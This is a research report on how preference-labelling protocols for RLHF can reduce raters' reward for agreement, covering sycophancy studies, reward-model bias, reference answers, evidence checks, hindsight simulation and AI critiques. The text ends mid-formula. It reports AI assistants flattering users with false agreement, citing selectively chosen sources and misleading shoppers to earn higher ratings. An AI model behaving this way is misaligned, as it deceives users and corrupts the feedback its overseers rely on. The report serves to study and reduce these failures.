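# Annotation protocols that reduce raters' reward for agreement in preference labels

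## How raters come to reward agreement, and how it is measured

Developers train AI assistants partly on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater, usually a paid worker, judged better. With enough labels, a developer can train a language model to write the kind of answer that raters choose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not write one or state a rule for what makes it good.

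A well-known weakness of preference labelling is agreement bias, the tendency of raters to favour an answer because it matches their own belief or the view that the user stated in the prompt. The user is whoever wrote the prompt, and may or may not be the rater. A model trained on labels with this bias can become sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a user's view when that view is wrong or unsupported. Annotation protocols, the rules that settle who the raters are, what they see and what instructions they follow, can reduce or increase this bias. To compare protocols, we need to explain where the bias comes from and measure it.

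### From a label to a trained assistant

A rater reads a prompt, sees two or more answers, and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the winner only has to be preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

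In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. The same person wrote the messages and judged the replies, which this report calls author-coupled labelling. The researchers told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often chose replies with broken web links. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

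OpenAI's project separated the two roles for most prompts. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time, mostly to prompts written by customers, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise labels. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

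The next step is to fit a reward model: a model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. (Some papers call it a preference model.) The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

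P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, answer A has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. A's lead equals the log-odds that it wins, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its chance of winning. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to minimize the average of −ln P(winner beats loser) over all the labels. This calculation treats labels that reward accuracy and labels that reward agreement the same way, so a reward model that fits its data perfectly will reproduce both.

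Finally, the developer trains the assistant on the scores. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the model it started as. In the idealised case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The number β sets the strength of optimisation. At β = 1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7 in favour of the higher-scoring answer. An alternative, best-of-N sampling, avoids the computation needed to train the assistant. It draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

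### Two sources of agreement bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a prompt in which a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. One reply says the user is basically right, and the other says muscle does not become fat. A mixed pair is a pair of answers like these, where one endorses the user's stated view and the other corrects it.

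Suppose the rater also thinks that muscle turns into fat. The reply that agrees with the user looks correct, the reply that corrects the user looks like an error, and the rater sincerely picks the wrong one. This is self-agreement, and the rater would have made the same choice if the user had asked the question neutrally.

Now suppose the rater knows that muscle does not turn into fat, but marks the other reply as more helpful because it is warm and supportive and the correction seems a little cold. The rater is siding with the user. Hiding the user's opinion would change this label, but more knowledge would not, because the rater already knows the user is wrong.

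Author-coupled labelling makes the two hard to tell apart, because the rater and the user are the same person. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it also makes the resulting models more sycophantic. Even when the roles are separate, a rater with no prior view and no particular sympathy for the user may choose the agreeing answer just because it is well written. That rater has simply failed to spot a falsehood, but a careless experimenter will count the choice as agreement bias.

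### The founding evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were the first to closely examine whether preference data itself rewards agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness portion of hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic's crowdworker project, and asked GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, concision and how well the reply matched the user's beliefs. They coded each comparison as +1, 0 or −1, then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the odds that raters prefer a reply when the other features are equal.

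The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to roughly 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances, so the crowdworkers gave weight to both accuracy and agreement.

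The effect is modest, and the agreement feature covers preferences as well as beliefs, so it includes appropriate agreement, such as respecting a user's wish for a vegetarian recipe. The control for truthfulness also depends on GPT-4's ability to spot errors. If GPT-4 called two replies equally truthful when one was false, the regression could attribute some of the effect of falsehood to another feature. And because hh-rlhf is author-coupled, the regression cannot separate self-agreement from siding with the user. A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three human datasets and found only a slight preference for validating answers, often largest where agreement was appropriate.

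The pattern may appear even without human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences from Gemma, an AI model that was given written principles explicitly discouraging sycophancy. The reward model still put a positive weight on sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues' other experiment put the choice between truth and agreement directly to raters. They assembled 266 common misconceptions, some from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast that debunks health fads, the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that the AI model Claude 2 gave to each being true. They then prepared three kinds of answer:

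- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", with no explanation;
- a detailed correction that explained why the user was wrong;
- a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception as persuasively as possible, the top-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Five crowdworkers judged each pairing of a sycophantic answer with a detailed correction, for 1,330 comparisons in all. None of them was the user who held the misconception, and the researchers barred them from using the internet or other fact-checking tools. The workers usually chose the correction, but they did so less often as the misconceptions got harder.

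The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 showed a similar weakness, scoring the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison was uneven, because the sycophantic answer was a polished paragraph and the correction was a single dismissive sentence. In a fairer comparison with detailed corrections, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

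These results are good evidence that unaided raters and the reward models built on their labels can fail to reward the truth, but weaker evidence about agreement bias. The sycophantic answers were written under instructions to deceive subtly, and there was no comparison condition in which the user stated no opinion. A worker who chose the falsehood may have already believed it, sided with the user, or been persuaded by a good argument. Because Claude 2's probability sets the difficulty, partly true claims will tend to fall in the hardest level, and Sharma and colleagues warn that some items may be factual. One claim at that level, that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, is at least arguable.

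The consequences for training were also mixed. When the researchers used the Claude 2 preference model to select among 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic, the selected answers were still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge. Selecting with the preference model still reduced sycophancy compared with no selection. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but some sycophancy was present before it began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

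### When biased labels make a model more sycophantic

Knowing that raters sometimes reward agreement does not settle whether training on their labels will increase it. Shapira and colleagues address this with one number per prompt, which they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Pair each agreeing answer the starting model might write with each correcting answer, and weight the pairs by how often the model writes those answers. For each pair, find the probability p that raters choose the agreeing answer. The statistic is the average log-odds that agreement wins:

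B = average over mixed pairs of ln(p / (1 − p))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for a pair equal the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score. Averaged over all mixed pairs, B is therefore the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting ones, so its sign shows which kind scores higher on average. Pairs of two agreeing answers or two correcting answers carry no information about this difference.

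The other step is how training uses the scores. When β is small, multiplying an answer's probability by e^(β × score) is nearly the same as multiplying it by 1 + β × score, so each answer's probability rises or falls in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If the starting model agrees with the false belief a fraction q of the time, that fraction changes by roughly β × q × (1 − q) × B. Every factor except B is positive, so light optimisation raises sycophancy on the prompt when B is positive and lowers it when B is negative. If the starting model almost never endorses the false belief, q is close to zero and the fraction will hardly change, whatever the labels are.

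B and the plain win rate can point in opposite directions. Suppose there are ten equally weighted mixed pairs, and raters choose the agreeing answer with probability 60% in nine of them and 2% in the tenth. The average win rate is 54%, which suggests a tilt towards agreement. But the log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −3.89 for the tenth, so the average over all ten is about −0.02. Although raters choose agreement more often than not, light optimisation reduces it very slightly, because the one pair that agreement almost always loses lowers the mean score of the agreeing answers.

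The word "light" is important there. Suppose that the ten pairs come from ten equally likely agreeing answers, each set against a correction that scores zero, and that the model starts out agreeing half the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of each of the nine popular agreeing answers by 1.5 and cuts the unpopular one to about a fiftieth. Agreement rises from 50% to about 57%, because the model almost stops giving the unpopular answer but gives the other nine more often. In this example, agreement falls only when β is below about 0.03, and rises above that. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that under strong optimisation a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of change. A protocol that brings B only slightly below zero therefore provides little safety.

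The argument also depends on the Bradley-Terry formula describing raters correctly, but real preferences vary with framing and can be circular, with a rater preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Shapira and colleagues show that the sign of B still gives the right answer if B is large enough compared with the formula's average error. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by 2 percentage points on average, B must exceed about 0.22, which corresponds to agreement winning a little over 55% of the time.

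### What public reward models do

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in mean scores, the downstream counterpart of B, in three public reward models that other groups had trained on human comparisons. They did not measure B on human raters. For each test prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's mistaken view and 64 with an instruction to correct it. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

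Correction scored higher than agreement on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on a large minority. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement as N grew, and on the remaining prompts it produced less. The result is limited because the reward models were small, at up to about 7 billion parameters, and developers often use much larger private ones. The two instructions may also have changed the style of the answers along with their content, so part of the difference in scores could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

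Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested stronger reward models and made the comparison cleaner by keeping only questions on which a model scored the correct option highest when the user offered no suggestion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the five models favored it on between 24% and 63% of these questions. The model that led a major public leaderboard did so on 31%. Because each model had scored the correct option highest without the suggestion, the user's opinion must have changed the scores, and a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the errors.

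Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by deleting a single direction from the models' internal activity. This method had worked on simpler biases, such as a preference for long answers, but here every change that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also had a side effect, typically less agreement with right ones. This is one reason to care about the labels, since it may not be possible to remove the bias from a reward model without side effects.

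### Label accuracy and the agreement gap

Comparing protocols requires measures of the labels themselves. Label accuracy is the share of labels that favour the answer independently known to be correct. The agreement gap is label accuracy when the truth matches a particular belief, minus label accuracy when the truth contradicts it. The gap measures siding with the user if the belief is the user's, and self-agreement if it is the rater's own. Measuring self-agreement takes extra work because researchers must find out what raters believe before showing them the answers.

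A protocol can improve one of these without improving the other. The invented figures below show how. The last two columns give label accuracy when users are right 50% and 80% of the time.

| Protocol | Accuracy, user right | Accuracy, user wrong | Agreement gap | Label accuracy (50% right) | Label accuracy (80% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelling | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 75% | 84% |
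| Raters get better information | 95% | 65% | 30 points | 80% | 89% |
| Raters cannot see the user's opinion | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 75% | 75% |

In this example, better information raises accuracy equally for both kinds of label, so the gap between them, which is the bias, does not change. Hiding the user's opinion removes the gap but gives raters no new knowledge. If users are right 80% of the time, hiding their opinion also lowers label accuracy from 84% to 75%, because a rater who leans towards the user is usually leaning towards the correct answer. A developer who wants correct labels overall will look at accuracy, while one worried about an assistant that flatters users into poor judgment should look at the gap, and especially at accuracy when the user is wrong.

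Proposals for reducing raters' bias towards agreement fall into four groups, according to what their supporters think has gone wrong. The first gives raters reference answers, evidence, critiques or opposing arguments, on the theory that people reward false agreement mainly because they cannot tell that it is false. The second hides the user's opinion from raters, or reverses it and checks whether their judgement changes, which makes sense if raters are siding with the user. The third gives raters guidelines that reward honest disagreement and screens for people who judge well. The fourth intervenes outside labelling, for example by penalising agreement during training, as Shapira and colleagues propose. Its supporters think no affordable change to labelling will remove the bias.

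## Informing the rater with reference answers and evidence checks

Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers usually chose corrections over sycophantic answers, but less often on harder misconceptions. If the raters simply liked agreement, they would have been drawn to the sycophantic answers on easy items too. They seem instead to want to reward the truth but sometimes be unable to identify it, which is a reason to give them better information. The same explanation applies to self-agreement, because a rater who shares the user's false belief is also trying to pick the right answer.

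Raters may sometimes side with the user only because they don't know the answer. Suppose a rater has no view on a yes-or-no question and knows that users are right about such questions 80% of the time. The odds are then 4 to 1 that the user is right, so it is reasonable to side with the user. Now give the rater a contrary answer from a source that is right 95% of the time, or 19 to 1. If the user and the source make mistakes independently, the odds that the user is right fall to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, and the rater should choose the reply that corrects the user. Better information can therefore narrow the agreement gap as well as raise accuracy, provided that raters favored the user because they thought the user was probably right, and not because they preferred the kinder reply.

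### How a reference answer changes the task

The most direct way to inform raters is to give them a reference answer, prepared in advance, to treat as correct. Good references take a long time to prepare. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write and check references for 160 business and finance questions, which took about an hour per question. Having an AI model draft the reference and a person verify it is faster, but skipping the verification is risky. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, they found 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

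Raters can see the reference at the start or after recording a first judgement. Showing it at the start is quick and keeps raters from committing to a view that they may then want to defend. Showing it later takes more time, but it records what each rater initially believed, which is needed to measure self-agreement. It also helps to catch bad references, because an item on which many competent raters initially disagree with the reference should be checked again.

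The rater's task then changes from choosing the better answer to checking whether an answer matches a reference. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of AI raters, includes typical instructions for human raters, who are asked to mark like a teacher grading an exam and to accept an answer that means the same as any one of the references. If the reference is "December 20", "December" fails, but "December 20, in Paris" passes if the extra detail is not wrong. Raters who feel they lack the knowledge to decide can mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", which sends it for further review.

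Protocol designers have to decide how closely an answer must match the reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to legal questions, the AI rater rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the disputed answers were consistent with the official answer but left out detail.

Asking raters whether a reply matches a reference answer leaves less room for tone and sympathy than asking which reply is better, so it may reduce siding with the user even among raters who already know the facts. But a developer who wants preference labels has to convert the matches into preferences. In a mixed pair on a factual question, usually only one reply can match, and that reply is labeled as preferred. When both replies match, or neither does, raters have to fall back on their ordinary preferences, including any bias in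 them.

### Judging with and without a reference

Krumdick and colleagues tested how reference answers affect AI raters. They collected 1,200 answers from six models, and three human annotators who could see the reference graded each one. They then built pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer and asked five AI models which was more correct. They measured agreement with the human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.30 means 65% agreement, and 0.83 means just under 92%.

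The results for GPT-4o depended heavily on whether the model had been able to answer the question itself:

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Kappa, questions it had answered correctly | Kappa, questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Expert-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The expert reference helped most where GPT-4o lacked the knowledge, as the information theory predicts. Other models showed the same pattern. For example, Phi 4, a smaller model, did no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly, but reached 0.75 with the expert reference.

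The study measured accuracy, and no user in it stated an opinion, so it doesn't show whether a judge sides with the user. It does come close to measuring self-agreement. If we treat GPT-4o's own answer as its belief, the difference between the two columns is a rough agreement gap, which the expert reference cut from 0.48 to 0.09. The gap is rough because the questions GPT-4o got wrong are also harder, and the incorrect answer in a pair need not be the one GPT-4o had given. Still, the middle row is consistent with self-agreement, since GPT-4o judged worse when it checked against its own wrong answer than when it had no reference.

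Other work on AI raters supports this. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models given reference answers judged accurately even on questions they had first answered incorrectly, and did not significantly favour their own answers. Without references, AI raters tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes this to most answers looking strong in isolation, and Kranti and Vajjala (2026) examined the problem in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Preference labelling partly avoids this generosity because the rater sees two answers side by side.

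Newer models than GPT-4o can answer more questions unaided, which makes the problem smaller. But when an AI rater can't answer a question itself, Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that its verdict is worth little without outside help.

Evidence on human raters is more limited. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the paper's authors rated answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, although the task did not require legal expertise. Krumdick and colleagues' annotators agreed less on a mix of finance, maths and reasoning questions. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers, and 14% ended with no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". Neither study had a comparison group without references, so the results show how consistently people rate when they have a reference, but not how much it helps them.

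### Wrong references and questions with several good answers

A protocol that requires raters to trust the reference will carry the reference's mistakes into the labels. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by editing expert answers to make them wrong while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the AI raters' kappa was 0.69 with a correct expert reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question did no harm overall, at 0.50, so the danger is a reference that looks relevant but contains an error. When AI raters accepted a correct answer despite a wrong reference, they had occasionally identified the mistake and overruled the reference, but more often they had failed to detect that the answer and the reference disagreed.

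References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified scored 0.61, fairly close to the expert-written ones. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it, and that checking AI drafts is good enough.

References can also shift agreement bias from the rater to the reference writer. Suppose that raters always follow the reference, and that references are right 98% of the time when the user is right but only 80% of the time when the user is wrong, because the writer sometimes shares the user's misconception. The agreement gap is then 18 points, all of it from the references. Hiring more raters will not help, because they all see the same reference. The problem is worst for common misconceptions, since they are common among reference writers too.

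Many prompts have several good answers, and a single reference can mislead even when it is correct. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared two tasks in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. In one, an AI rater checked answers to questions with a single correct answer. In the other, it looked for errors in summaries of news articles, where many different summaries can be good. They scored the rater by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it did not flag, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

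| What the AI rater saw besides the text under review | Questions with one answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source material | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

The rater did much worse when given a correct reference summary along with the article, wrongly flagging 70% of the sound sentences instead of 31%. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a summary can include a true detail that the reference omits, which the rater then treats as unsupported. The reference helped a lot on the other task, partly because a correct answer there mostly repeats the reference. Both results measure only accuracy and come from a single AI rater, though they held up when the researchers reran the judgements.

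In preference labelling, reference answers suit factual questions, such as whether muscle turns into fat, much better than requests for advice. If a user asks whether to accept a job in another city, a single reference would lead raters to reward agreement with its author. Several references covering the range of good answers would help, as would a list of facts that any good answer must respect.

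### Checking answers against quoted sources

With evidence checks, raters do not need to know the answer in advance. The assistant must cite sources for its claims, and raters check the claims against those sources. Three projects developed this idea for AI assistants in 2021 and 2022. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a version of GPT-3, searched the web and quoted the pages it used. Raters compared pairs of answers with the quotations beside them.

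*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, in which software confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in its source. Raters then judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. They judged these separately because a fluent guess may be plausible but unsupported, and a well-sourced fact may have little to do with the question. The reward model trained on these ratings also let GopherCite decline to answer when its confidence was low.

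DeepMind then added evidence to dialogue in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The paper's model, Sparrow, could issue a search query, and the interface could show raters the results as supporting evidence, so they could judge a factual reply by the same two standards.

Checking that a quotation supports an answer is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer is true. If a fitness blog states that muscle turns into fat, a quotation from it supports the sycophantic reply. The software will confirm that the quotation is real, a careful rater will mark the reply as both plausible and supported, and the false answer may win the label. An accurate quotation can also mislead because the next sentence qualifies it or newer research has overturned it.

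The more serious problem is that the assistant chooses the source. Suppose that one web page in 20 endorses a user's misconception. An assistant that looks through 50 pages has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.95^50), and it can quote that page without mentioning the others. Training on labels that reward convincing support will teach the assistant to pick sources that raters find convincing. A query worded around the user's false belief will also tend to turn up pages that share it. An evidence check can therefore make sycophancy harder to spot, because the agreeing answer comes with a citation.

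One remedy is for someone other than the assistant to choose the evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of something close to this with 80 crowdworkers. Each worker judged whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a game in which people wrote statements designed to fool others. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs selected by a search system. Another group saw the claim with a short explanation from ChatGPT, based on the same paragraphs, of why it was true or false, and a further group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

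| What workers saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, ChatGPT's verdict right | Accuracy, ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

This is good evidence that information improves human judgement. The explanations and the paragraphs each raised accuracy by about 15 points, and workers took about one minute per claim with the explanations, against two and a half with the paragraphs. But workers tended to believe the explanations whether or not they were right, and when the explanations were wrong, they did worse than workers with no help. Showing the paragraphs alongside the explanation did not solve this. On claims where the explanation was wrong, accuracy with both was 43%, still below the 54% with the paragraphs alone, though with 16 workers in each group the difference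 could be chance.

The 2023 version of ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. If we hold the workers' accuracy in each column fixed, explanations lead to higher average accuracy than paragraphs when more than about 70% of the verdicts are right. Today's models would easily exceed that threshold on claims like these, so explanations may now be the better choice for average accuracy. Raters would still find the remaining errors hard to catch, and the errors would be worse if the explanation came from a model that shared the assistant's mistakes. Paragraphs are safer when a developer cares most about those cases.

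Si and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement bias. No user stated an opinion, and the researchers did not ask workers what they believed beforehand. Still, the workers' comments hint that some agreed with claims that matched their own beliefs. In 46% of the cases where workers misjudged a claim despite a correct explanation, they said they had relied on personal knowledge or guessed. Correct information does not help raters who trust a faulty memory more, as when one worker accepted a false claim about a music room in Alcatraz after remembering something similar from a tour.

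Kumar and colleagues' newer tests, again on AI raters, show how much the choice of evidence matters. They asked three models with very different prices, including Claude Opus 4.8, whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even the weakest model with the document did far better than the most capable model without it. Some of this gap is inevitable, since nobody can know what a document supports without reading it, but raters face the same situation whenever an assistant summarises a source they cannot see.

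In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its sources did not give enough information to answer. An AI rater given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it identified one that gave a price range per square foot.

However, when Kumar and colleagues gave the rater a document that belonged to a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the right document reduced them to 7.5. The length of the evidence mattered less than its relevance. With just the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the rater found nearly as many errors as with the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the rater to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms by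 about 14%. The same changes might help human raters and would save them reading time, but these tests measured only the accuracy of AI raters. Short extracts also raise again the question of who selects them, because an extract chosen for its closeness to the assistant's claim could easily leave out the sentence that qualifies that claim.

### Feedback after the rater sees the consequences

References and quotations can be of little help when the value of an answer depends on what happens after the user acts on it. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television meets every requirement will be happy with the assistant until the television arrives, so asking for a rating before then rewards the assistant for raising expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer, which they call reinforcement learning from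 hindsight simulation.

Their main test was a simulated shop. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and decided whether to buy. An AI model played the customer and produced the preference labels by comparing pairs of interactions, either right after the decision or after learning how it turned out. The researchers then trained assistants on each kind of label. They scored each customer's result as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with a lower score for paying more than necessary.

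The method works because an assistant can change what customers expect but not what a product does. A false claim about resolution can raise an immediate rating, but it will lower a rating given after the customer discovers the truth. This holds only if the simulated outcome does not depend on the assistant's claims. If the simulator took the television's resolution from the conversation, a false claim of 8K would carry into the outcome, and the incentive to exaggerate would return.

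With immediate feedback, one assistant based on Llama 2 earned nearly perfect satisfaction ratings while its customers' average result fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the ratings were lower but the average result was +0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants based on Llama 3 with 200 people, randomly assigning half to the assistant trained on immediate feedback and half to the one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

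| Assistant's training labels | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Customer's result | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so ordinary feedback from these participants would not have distinguished a misleading assistant from a much more honest one. Once participants learned the outcome, the difference was obvious, and they changed their ratings when the assistant had misled them. This is some of the most direct human evidence for the information view, because the same people judged the same interaction both times.

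The study by Liang and colleagues is weaker evidence about agreement bias. The customers had requirements rather than mistaken opinions, the training labels came from an AI model, and the study measured how well customers did rather than whether labels favoured agreement. Liang and colleagues also tested the assistants separately for sycophancy by measuring how often answers shifted when the user's stated preference changed. Answers shifted 68.5% of the time for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training on hindsight feedback. These differences are small compared with the change in customers' results.

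Hindsight is also unusually easy in the shop because each product either meets the requirement or does not, so the revealed outcome is in effect a delayed reference answer. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so an assistant that wrongly talked a customer out of a good purchase would not get a bad rating for it. Many false beliefs are never exposed by later events. Someone who leaves a conversation still thinking that muscle turns into fat may never face a consequence that shows the belief is wrong, and a simulation of that person's future would give the rater little reason to mark the answer down.

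## Showing raters AI-written critiques

Simulated outcomes help only when a false belief eventually harms the user. With a critique, a short written criticism of an answer, raters can see the error immediately, even if the user would never have noticed it.

Critiques should help because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. A rater who shares the belief behind an answer has little reason to suspect an error. But if a critique of the reply about muscle turning into fat states that the two are different tissues and that unused muscle shrinks, even a rater who shares the misconception has a specific claim to look up and may reconsider. Critiques will help less with raters who are siding with the user.

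In a typical protocol, an AI model called the critic reads the prompt and each answer and writes several criticisms, often attached to quoted passages. The rater accepts, edits or rejects each criticism, adds anything the critic missed, and then labels the answers. Unlike reference answers, critiques need no expert preparation, and raters can use them for requests for advice that have many good answers.

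### The first large test

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested AI-written critiques at OpenAI on short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article. They trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them. Raters then listed the flaws in summaries written by the model, by people trying to write good ones, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Raters worked unaided for half their work, and for the other half they saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click.

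| Measure | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid, misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |

Raters found about 50% more flaws when they were shown AI-written critiques. Most of the extra flaws were minor, often omissions from the summary, but raters also found more major and critical ones. They relied heavily on the model's wording, editing only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

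The fall in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 shows that the critiques made raters stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. A rater who accepts an invented flaw also gives a lower rating, and Saunders and colleagues had no objective standard for a good summary. Strictness alone also doesn't improve preference labels, because if critiques take 0.7 points off both answers in a pair, the same answer still wins. Critiques improve the label only if they lower the rater's opinion of the worse answer more than of the better one.

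The planted flaws are better evidence because the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them and checked whether raters had caught it. They also judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid. The valid share hardly changed while the total number of criticisms rose, so raters must also have made more invalid ones, roughly 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23.

Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a sensible label either. In one story, soldiers take away a girl's father, but the misleading summary says they take her mother. The unaided rater and the rater with critiques both caught this. The unaided rater gave the summary 5 out of 7, while the rater with critiques called the flaw critical and still gave the summary 7.

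Saunders and colleagues had first tested critiques on the task most relevant here, choosing between two answers. They treated the combined judgement of five unaided raters as the truth and checked whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. Model-written critiques produced a small improvement that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. The five-rater standard would also be a poor one for studying agreement bias, because if most of the five held a misconception, a critique that corrected one rater's view would count as a failure.

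### Invented flaws, and people working with critics

Two years later, OpenAI had a stronger critic of computer code, CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

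CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did.

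A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of passages criticised

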